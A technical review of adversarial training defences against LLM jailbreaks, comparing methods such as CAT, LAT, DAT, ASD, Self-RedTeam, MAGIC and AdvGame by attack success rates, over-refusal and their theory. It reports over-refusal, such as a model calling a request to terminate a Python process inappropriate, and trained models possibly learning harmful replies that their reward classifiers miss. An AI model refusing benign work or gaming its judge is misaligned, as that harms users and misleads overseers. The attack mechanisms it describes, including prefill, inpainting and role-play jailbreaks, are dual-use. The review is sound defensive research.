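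The run took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks that didn't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary chat version of Mistral.

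That modest drop understated the problem. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would answer a politely worded question about building a bomb. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Common benchmarks missed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation.

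Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffix with small shifts to the embeddings of the prompt's own tokens. Their search takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Each token's embedding could move by at most 5–10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. By their count, an attack needed 20 passes through the network instead of 2,570 for R2D2, and an update of the model took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes. They estimated that a whole training run was at least 299 times cheaper.

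They had two versions of the loss. The first, CAT, uses the "toward" and "away" losses plus ordinary conversations. They tried R2D2's fading penalty as the away loss but couldn't find a model that was robust and still useful, so they used the plain log-likelihood with a cut-off to keep training from pushing it too far. The second version, CAPO, minimises

$$\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. The loss is lowest when $g$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, so the model gains nothing by making the harmful answer ever less likely. CAPO needs no separate conversation data.

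The researchers tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT, compared with 40% for the R2D2 model, and CAT caused far fewer needless refusals. PAIR still often worked on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B after CAT. With CAPO, Phi-3-Mini resisted all three main attacks on all 40 test requests, though zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. CAPO without the embedding attacks gave no extra robustness, so the gain depended on searching for those attacks.

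It isn't obvious why training against internal shifts that don't correspond to any text should protect a model against typed prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) approaches the question through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't show protection against attacks other than suffixes.

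Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation deeper into the network. They reasoned that the middle layers represent a prompt more abstractly than its tokens do, so an attack there might have the same effect as many wordings. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary changes the activations for the prompt, but not for the answer, at four layers spread through the network, with a limit on the size of the change at each. The defender's loss again has a toward part, an away part and a part that preserves ordinary behaviour.

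Combined with embedding attacks, this needed nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate was 3.3%, down from 14.3% with plain refusal training, and GCG's was 0.9%, down from 3.9%. MMLU fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

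### Prompts outside the adversary's reach

These results looked much worse when researchers tried other attacks and harder benign prompts. Hu and colleagues tested several defences on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. In the table, "any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and "XSTest" is the share of safe but dangerous-looking prompts the model answered. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

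| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

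(MixAT mixes token-level attacks with embedding attacks. The fifth attack, not shown, samples 1,000 answers to the unaltered request.)

Inpainting broke every earlier defence on at least 77% of requests. It uses a diffusion language model to write prompts that would naturally come before a given harmful answer, rather than searching for a weakness in a particular model. A diffusion model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, so researchers can fix the answer and have the model fill in the question, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and can only continue a prompt.

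Hu and colleagues explain the failures by separating two errors. The first is failing to find the worst small change to a given prompt, which GCG and embedding attacks are meant to reduce. The second is starting from too few kinds of prompt. For example, a past-tense version of a request uses different words and may have a different length, so no small shift in the original's embeddings produces it.

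Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), tries to reduce both errors. For each of 100 harmful requests, a diffusion model writes 1,000 prompts that fit the start of a compliant answer. The researchers run these on the model they want to protect, have a judge score the replies, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per request. Training then perturbs the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts as in CAT and minimises

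$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\hat y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $y$ is a refusal and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty on ordinary conversations. The perturbation has practically no size limit, and only the number of search steps (20 or 40) restrains it.

The two parts of the method defend against different attacks. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbing them lowered Inpainting's success rate to 23% but left Best-of-N's at 88%. CAT lowered Best-of-N's rate but left Inpainting's high, and DAT lowered both.

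The effectiveness of the prompts mattered more than their number. Inpainting still succeeded 54% of the time with one effective prompt per request, 22% with 16 effective prompts, and 61% with the 16 least effective prompts.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the harmful prompts that occur in natural language, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

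$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ in distribution from natural ones. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 1. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, since nobody has the true distribution of harmful prompts. The loss is also a difference of log-likelihoods with no limits, and the researchers removed CAT's cut-offs because the model became more robust without them. The theorem therefore supports the general idea better than it supports the training they ran.

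DAT's advantage in the table comes almost entirely from Inpainting, which generates its test prompts the same way DAT generates its training prompts, though for different requests. On the other attacks, MixAT did about as well as DAT or slightly better. The paper gives past-tense and translated requests as motivation, but neither is among the five attacks.

PAIR succeeded more often against DAT when Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran it with their own code. On Qwen2.5-14B, its success rate against the released DAT model was 35%, compared with the 0% Hu and colleagues had measured, and the success rate for any attack rose from 18% to 44%. For LAT on Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate rose from 15% to 56%. Because the models were the same, either the original tests overestimated their robustness to this kind of attack or the new judge counted responses as successful attacks more readily. Results for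 the other attacks mostly agreed closely, which makes the implementation of PAIR the more likely explanation.

### When the answer starts safely and then turns harmful

All these adversaries change the input to make a harmful answer likely from its first word. A model can resist them just by learning to start its answers with "Sorry".

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way language models continue whatever they have started. Suppose that after a harmful request, a model gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, but once it has begun refusing, it gives each later word of the refusal 0.95. Training pushes up each word's logit with a force of one minus the word's probability, which is 0.95 for the first word and 0.05 for each of the others. Training therefore changes the opening but leaves the rest nearly as it was,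 including the model's tendency to continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

They prove that this concentration persists throughout training if the later words have probabilities close to 1. In their measurements on two Llama models, those probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, where their bound on the gradient is no tighter than one that holds for any set of probabilities. The effect is probably real, but the proof covers a more extreme case than the one they measured.

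A common test for this weakness is a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. Users can do this with open-weight models but not in an ordinary chat window. Lyu and colleagues instead let the model begin refusing, cut it off at a random point and inserted part of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then failed to refuse in more than 75% of cases.

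Their defence, adversarial safety alignment, searches for the worst place to make this insertion. For each harmful request, the algorithm tries 32 positions in a refusal and inserts the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. It scores the resulting partial answer $\tau$ by

$$\Phi(\tau)=H(\tau)-R(\tau).$$

$H$ is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer, and $R$ is the same quantity for whichever of four short refusals is most likely at that point. If one position has $H=-0.5$ and $R=-2$, its score is $H-R=1.5$. If another has $H=-1.5$ and $R=-1$, its score is $-0.5$, so the algorithm chooses the first position and trains the model to give the full refusal from there. The attacker maximises $\Phi$ while the defender minimises a cross-entropy, so the game is general-sum.

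The researchers compared this with training the model to recover only from harmful openings. The ranges below are attack success rates, in percent, across inserted text of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Model and training | Insertion attack | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refusals only | 77–86 | 75–84 |
| Llama-2-7B, recovery from harmful openings | 18–34 | 4–21 |
| Llama-2-7B, recovery from worst insertion | 3–6 | 7–21 |
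| Gemma-2-9B, recovery from harmful openings | 13–25 | 7–23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recovery from worst insertion | 0–7 | 14–29 |

Searching the whole answer helped a lot against insertions but gave no advantage against prefills, and on Gemma it did somewhat worse. Again, each model was generally most robust to the attack it had trained on. The training also gave some protection against ordinary prompt attacks. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1%.

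In the insertion and prefill tests, an attack counted as a success if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This rule would count gibberish as harmful and an apology followed by harmful instructions as safe. A model that refused everything would also do very well in these tests. Lyu and colleagues included a loss on benign instructions to preserve usefulness, but they report no scores for general ability or over-refusal.

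### Recovery from the model's own harmful answers

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found the same kind of shallow refusal in DAT. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B no longer refused directly. It rarely complied, and mostly produced broken text, either stopping at once or repeating a token in a loop.

The model's probabilities suggest why. DAT had made its stock phrase, "Sorry, I can't do that", more likely after a harmful request, but other refusals had become much less likely. The average log-probability per token fell by 45.5 for a set of generic refusals and by 105.8 for harmful answers. The second drop shrank the typical probability of each token by a factor of about $10^{46}$. Drops this large are far more than safety requires, and they look like the runaway effect of a sign-flipped log-likelihood in a method with the cut-offs removed.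 On Llama-3-8B the drops were smaller, at 9.6 and 23.3.

Their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), has no fixed refusal and no penalty on a fixed harmful answer. It uses two copies of the same model. The "student" receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. The "teacher", a frozen copy, sees the original request, which it would normally refuse. If a judge marks the student's answer as harmful, the algorithm goes through it token by token and asks what each copy would write next at that point. It then moves the student's probabilities $p$ towards the teacher's probabilities $q$ by reducing

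$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose that, a few words into a harmful answer, the student has a 95% chance of continuing and a 5% chance of turning back, while the teacher's chances are 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.70, and reducing it makes the student more likely to turn back. Ordinary training on refusals doesn't directly train the student at this point, because the refusal text doesn't contain the harmful opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, if a model's behaviour at different points could vary independently, two models could have the same loss under such training while one always recovers from a harmful opening and the other never does. In a real network, the points share parameters, so training at one affects others.

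They also prove that the student's chance of recovering differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the expected total divergence over the rest of the answer. If $K$ is 0.02, the chances differ by at most 10 percentage points. But $K$ adds up over tokens, so an average divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K=2$. The bound is then 1, which is true of any two probabilities. The bound also offers no protection if the teacher itself wouldn't recover. For Llama, the researchers added an instruction telling the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

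ASD goes back to searching for real prompts. In each round, the researchers ran about 228,000 attempts against the current model, using GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Inpainting and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. They kept up to 16 successes for each request and type of attack. For Qwen, the first round produced 5,784 usable attacks covering 99 of the 100 training requests. The fifth round produced 11, covering nine requests.

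A second loss, the benign anchor, applies the same divergence to ordinary prompts, with the same text given to both copies. The table shows the results, as percentages, for 100 other harmful requests. "Any attack" covers the same five types as before, which exclude AutoDAN.

| Model | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 92 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
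| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 35 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 3 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 70 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 56 | 92 | 96 | 52.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 38 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 0 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

MMLU scores hardly change, but XSTest scores are very poor. The ASD version of Qwen answered fewer than a third of the safe prompts, while the six commercial models tested in August 2026 refused less than 3% of them. The ASD version refused 68% of questions that used a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, compared with 8% before training. When asked how to terminate a Python process, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

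Some of the robustness may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind. An experiment with the benign anchor shows how easily this can happen. After one round of ASD on Llama without the anchor, at least one attack succeeded on only 1% of harmful requests, but the model answered none of the 250 safe XSTest prompts. With the anchor, it answered 75.6% of them, but attacks succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests.

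The best evidence that ASD does more than increase refusals is the final comparison on Llama. The ASD and DAT versions answered about the same share of safe prompts (44.0% and 42.4%), but attacks succeeded on 8% of requests against the ASD version and 47% against the DAT version. However, the setup favoured ASD in several ways. ASD trained on PAIR, which caused most of DAT's failures. Half of the prompts in ASD's benign anchor for Llama were safe requests that resemble harmful ones, much like those in XSTest. The researchers also reported the seventh of ten rounds because it had the lowest attack success rate on the test requests, and the rate had risen to 16% by the tenth. They ran each configuration only once.

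Errors by the judge could make the measured failure rates too low or too high. The same classifier, StrongREJECT, selected the training examples and scored the final tests, so the model could have learned to produce harmful answers that the classifier misses. The classifier also flags some harmless answers. In one case, it rated as harmful a post arguing that gambling addicts should never take out payday loans. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unaltered harmful request, ASD on Llama failed on 5% of requests and DAT on none. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, nearly 10% of requests would have at least one harmless answer flagged. DAT was less exposed to this error because 99.7% of its 100,000 answers were identical.

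The new method was meant to help models recover from a harmful opening, but it clearly improved recovery only on Qwen. There, ASD refused more often than DAT after every opening of 1 to 16 tokens. One of its answers began by offering a script to track people's locations without their consent, then continued, "Just kidding, that's illegal, unethical, and against the law". On Llama, after eight supplied tokens, both versions complied 9% of the time, while DAT explicitly refused 16% of the time and ASD 6%.

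## Training an attacker model against a defender model

Adversarial Self-Distillation needed about 228,000 attack attempts per round, all from five search methods that never improved. A language model trained to attack can write a new prompt in one pass, and further training can improve its attacks as the defender changes. Reinforcement learning makes this practical because it needs only a score for each finished prompt and reply, without calculating how changing a word would affect the loss.

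Trainers then have to decide what to reward the attacker for, and whether it should share a network with the defender.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a seed prompt, which is either harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, or benign but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The model is first instructed to act as the attacker and rewrite the seed, either disguising a harmful request or making a benign one look suspicious. It is then instructed to act as the defender and reply to the rewritten prompt. In both roles, it begins by writing private reasoning that neither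 the opponent nor the judge sees. The benign seeds are needed because a defender that faced only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains $a$ for a harmless reply and loses $a$ for a harmful one. It also gains $b$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses $b$ for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total.

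| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $a+b$ | $-a-b$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $a-b$ | $b-a$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-a-b$ | $a+b$ |
| Benign | Harmless answer | $a+b$ | $-a-b$ |
| Benign | Refusal | $a-b$ | $b-a$ |
| Benign | Harmful answer | $b-a$ | $a-b$ |

The ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters because, if they are equal, refusing a benign prompt and answering it with something harmful both score zero. In the table, a safe, general answer to a dangerous question also scores $2b$ less than a refusal, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion reward favoured the general answer.

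Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both players receive one for keeping their reasoning separate from their answers. The attacker receives the other if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed prompt, which discourages the attacker from turning a benign request into a harmful one.

The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and benign requests. The attacker rewrote half of the 26,000 prompts, and the defender received the rest unchanged. Because one network played both roles and received opposite rewards for them, Liu and colleagues compared each score only with others from the same role, a step they found critical. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. In the main version, they also added a cross-entropy loss on the original model's answers to 30,000 ordinary prompts, because training on the game alone could make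 the model worse at conversation.

### Why an equilibrium would be safe

The case for this design includes a short theorem about a simplified game. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. It is −1 if the reply is unsafe and zero or more if it is safe, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. With $\pi_A$ for the attacker's strategy and $\pi_D$ for the defender's, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

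The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. The argument takes three steps.

1. A defender that refuses everything scores zero against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to that strategy, so its expected reward is already at least zero.
2. The attacker can't lower that reward by switching either, even to a strategy of sending one particular prompt every time. The defender's expected reward on that prompt must therefore also be at least zero.
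3. An unsafe reply to the prompt would score −1, which contradicts the second step. Since the choice of prompt was arbitrary, the reply to every prompt is safe.

"Safe" here means whatever the judge scores at zero or above, so a harmful text that WildGuard misses counts as safe under the theorem. The theorem describes an equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training reaches one.

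A useless defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which refusing is the best possible reply. The defender can't do better on the prompts it receives, and the attacker gets zero whatever it sends, so neither gains by changing alone. The benign seeds are meant to prevent this outcome in training, but the proof doesn't use them.

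The payoffs in the table fit the theorem's assumptions only if $a$ is larger than $b$, because otherwise a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores zero or more. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, and write that the guarantee then holds unchanged. But one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing benign requests, which rules out the all-refusing defender used in the proof's first step. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely. Assuming such a defender exists seems reasonable, but it is a stronger assumption than that the defender can refuse every prompt.

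### From safe on average to safe every time

A language model samples its replies at random, so the second step limits only the average reward. Suppose that on some rarely used prompt the defender gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, scoring −1, and a good safe answer otherwise, scoring 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.35. If the defender's equilibrium reward is no higher than that, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, and the occasional harmful answer remains.

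Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap with a stricter idea of equilibrium. They treat the exchange as a sequential game, in which the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before replying. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the defender to reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big]\quad\text{for every } x.$$

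If we again assume that some fallback reply scores at least zero, the best available score on any prompt is at least zero. A defender that maximises its expected reward gives only replies with that best score, so every reply it might give is safe. In the example, the defender would have to drop the harmful answer, which would raise its reward from 0.35 to 0.5.

This guarantee is better, but it does not depend on the attacker. It would also hold for a defender trained without an opponent, as long as the defender ended up replying optimally to every prompt. A real language model can only approach that condition, because it gives every possible text some nonzero probability. The theorem is still useful because it sets a target that includes prompts the training attacker has not produced.

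(The order of moves looks like the reverse of adversarial training for image classifiers, where trainers fix the model and the adversary then searches. Both orders are realistic. A developer has to commit to a model's weights before attackers see it, but within a conversation the reply comes after the prompt.)

### Separate networks

MAGIC gives the attacker its own network. Safety-trained models often refuse to rewrite harmful requests, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on examples. These included 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests, made with 20 techniques such as role play and persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the reasoning for each rewrite.

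The two models then trained in turns, each while the other was frozen. The defender wrote several replies to each attack, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The attacker wrote several versions of each request and learned in the same way.

As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for correct formatting. But in MAGIC, the original request determines whether the defender should have refused, and the reward has no term for keeping the rewrite faithful to that request. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless question and the defender answers it sensibly, the defender is penalized $b$ for failing to refuse. The attacker then gets $2b$ more than it would from a refusal, even though it has only changed the subject.

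Wen and colleagues argue that when the attacker and defender share a network, their gradients push the same parameters in opposite directions. The clearest sign of this problem is in Self-RedTeam, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of requests to write an attack when playing the attacker, so some of the defender's tendency to refuse had carried over. Qwen2.5 models refused at most 0.11%, so the problem seems to lie more with particular models than with self-play in general.

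Leakage in the other direction is more worrying, because a shared model that can write good attacks under the right instructions keeps that ability after release. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest precautions, including a separate safety classifier and restricted downloads. In favour of sharing, they point out that it saves the memory a second model would need, and that a model attacking itself targets its own weaknesses.

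### When the attacker profits from nonsense

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also use separate networks for the attacker and defender, but they don't make the two objectives exact opposites. In their method, AdvGame, a judge compares two replies and chooses the better one. The defender should produce the better "deflection" (a safe reply with related information) for a harmful request, and the more compliant answer for a benign one.

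Suppose the attacker wins whenever the defender loses. Gibberish is a bad response whether the defender should have deflected or answered, so the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. This may be much easier than getting it to produce harmful output, and a defender trained against such attacks would learn little about resisting jailbreaks.

AdvGame addresses this by swapping the two goals. The attacker's goal is for the defender to comply with harmful requests and deflect benign ones, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind for the other. The scores below are invented, with 1 for achieving a goal and 0 for missing it.

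| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker, exact opposite | Attacker, swapped goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Compliance | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Deflection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gets as much reward for gibberish as for a successful jailbreak when its objective is the exact opposite of the defender's, but gets none for gibberish when the goals are swapped instead. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request always scores lower than one that keeps it.

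The objection is sound for a judge that grades deflection and compliance, but it fits Self-RedTeam poorly. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish harmless, and perhaps not a refusal. If so, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would give the attacker a reward of $b-a$, well below the $a+b$ for real harm. In reply to a benign prompt, it would give the defender the top score. This is the opposite loophole, and only the KL penalty and the loss on ordinary answers discourage the defender from using it.

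So whether a zero-sum game rewards gibberish depends on how the judge scores it. MAGIC also shows that a nearly zero-sum game between separate models can produce a much safer defender. Paulus and colleagues don't list an ablation that changes only the attacker's payoff, which would have tested their objection directly.

### A best reply that ignores the attacker

Paulus and colleagues do prove something useful about their game. For each prompt, the defender maximises its expected reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The solution has a known form:

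$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.4, and the safe reply has a reward 1 higher. The ideal defender still gives the harmful reply 36% of the time with $\beta=1$, but only 0.007% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

This formula does not include the attacker's strategy. The attacker controls how often a prompt appears, but the defender's best reply to that prompt is the same however often it appears. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the best move depends on what the opponent tends to play, and two learners can keep cycling through strategies. Here the defender has a fixed target, and the attacker has a single best strategy against it. Together, that target and that strategy form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

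The proof assumes that the reply to each prompt can be set independently. In a real network, training on one prompt changes the replies to others. The attacker's choice of prompts therefore affects what the defender learns, which is the practical reason for having an attacker.

The second problem is that the reward depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The same prompt, such as a question about one step in a penetration test, could come from a harmful or a harmless request, and the best reply depends on how often it comes from a harmful one. The attacker influences that frequency, so the defender's best reply depends on the attacker in the dual-use cases that were already hardest to label.

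This result also does not guarantee safety. If the reference model gives a harmful reply any probability, the KL penalty keeps that probability above zero, as the example shows.

### Results for Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 27.8% to 16.1% on HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks and from 86.4% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The model still answered 97.9% of WildJailbreak's benign requests that look harmful, compared with 99.2% before training.

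The safety improvement of "up to 95%" in the abstract matches the drop in the success rate of undisguised harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The improvements were smaller against attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 88% to 80%.

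Compared with latent adversarial training, Self-RedTeam gives up some robustness for much more usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench's jailbreaks worked 2.3% of the time after latent adversarial training and 13.8% after Self-RedTeam. But the first model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the second answered 94.8%. (The figure of 0.4% is far worse than the 44% Hu and colleagues found for that method on Llama-3-8B, so it may say something about this particular run.)

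### AdvGame and MAGIC compared with Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues tested both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table's first three columns show attack success rates, and the last two show the shares of benign prompts answered, all in percent. DAN is a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | WildJailbreak, benign | XSTest |
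|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 88.0 |

AdvGame does very well on Qwen, greatly improving safety while lowering compliance by a few percentage points. The results on Llama are worse. With either method, Llama still refuses more than a quarter of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, and AdvGame barely protects it from DAN prompts. Self-RedTeam's XSTest score fell, reflecting some of this over-refusal, but AdvGame's score rose, so XSTest did not detect its over-refusal at all.

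The Llama baseline may also be weak. Paulus and colleagues trained that Self-RedTeam model from the public code, and it answered 72.8% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, while the original researchers reported 93.6% for theirs. The two teams got nearly the same figure for the untrained model, so a difference between judges probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

AdvGame seems to do well on general quality. Its Llama model scored 41.0 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, up from 33.6. AdvGame also trained a Self-RedTeam model, which scored 13.6.

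Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for MAGIC, but with Qwen3Guard as the judge. They copied Self-RedTeam's figures for Llama from the Self-RedTeam paper, which used other judges.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | WildJailbreak, benign | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 36.3 | 70.1 | 32.7 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 98.0 | 90.4 |
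| Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | 5.5 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 96.8 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 21.3 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.4 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MAGIC | 1.7 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 96.8 | 93.2 |

On these figures, MAGIC has the best trade-off on Llama because it is much safer than Self-RedTeam and refuses only slightly more often than the original model. However, Qwen3Guard also supplied the rewards during MAGIC's training, and there is reason to distrust it as a test judge.

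The reason is a second experiment in the same paper, which used GPT-4o as the judge instead. On HarmBench requests without jailbreaks, the two judges agreed about the original Qwen2.5-7B: Qwen3Guard found harmful output for 25.0% of requests and GPT-4o for 25.6%. They disagreed about the trained models. Qwen3Guard found harmful output for 1.9% of requests with MAGIC and 4.7% with Self-RedTeam, while GPT-4o found it for 13.4% and 19.4%. Safety classifiers supplied the rewards for both trained models, so both may have learned to write harmful replies that such classifiers tend to miss. Different test settings could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of the sevenfold gap for MAGIC.

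Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out for their method by training with Qwen3Guard and testing with WildGuard. The gains remained, but the two classifiers do the same job and may well make the same mistakes. Their tests with PAIR are more convincing because HarmBench's classifier scored them.

### Attacks aimed at the trained model

The HarmBench jailbreaks in the tables above were written in advance, mostly for other models. Both teams also ran attacks directly on their own Qwen2.5-7B defenders. TAP, a relative of PAIR, explores a branching tree of rewrites. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

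| Model | Tested by | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
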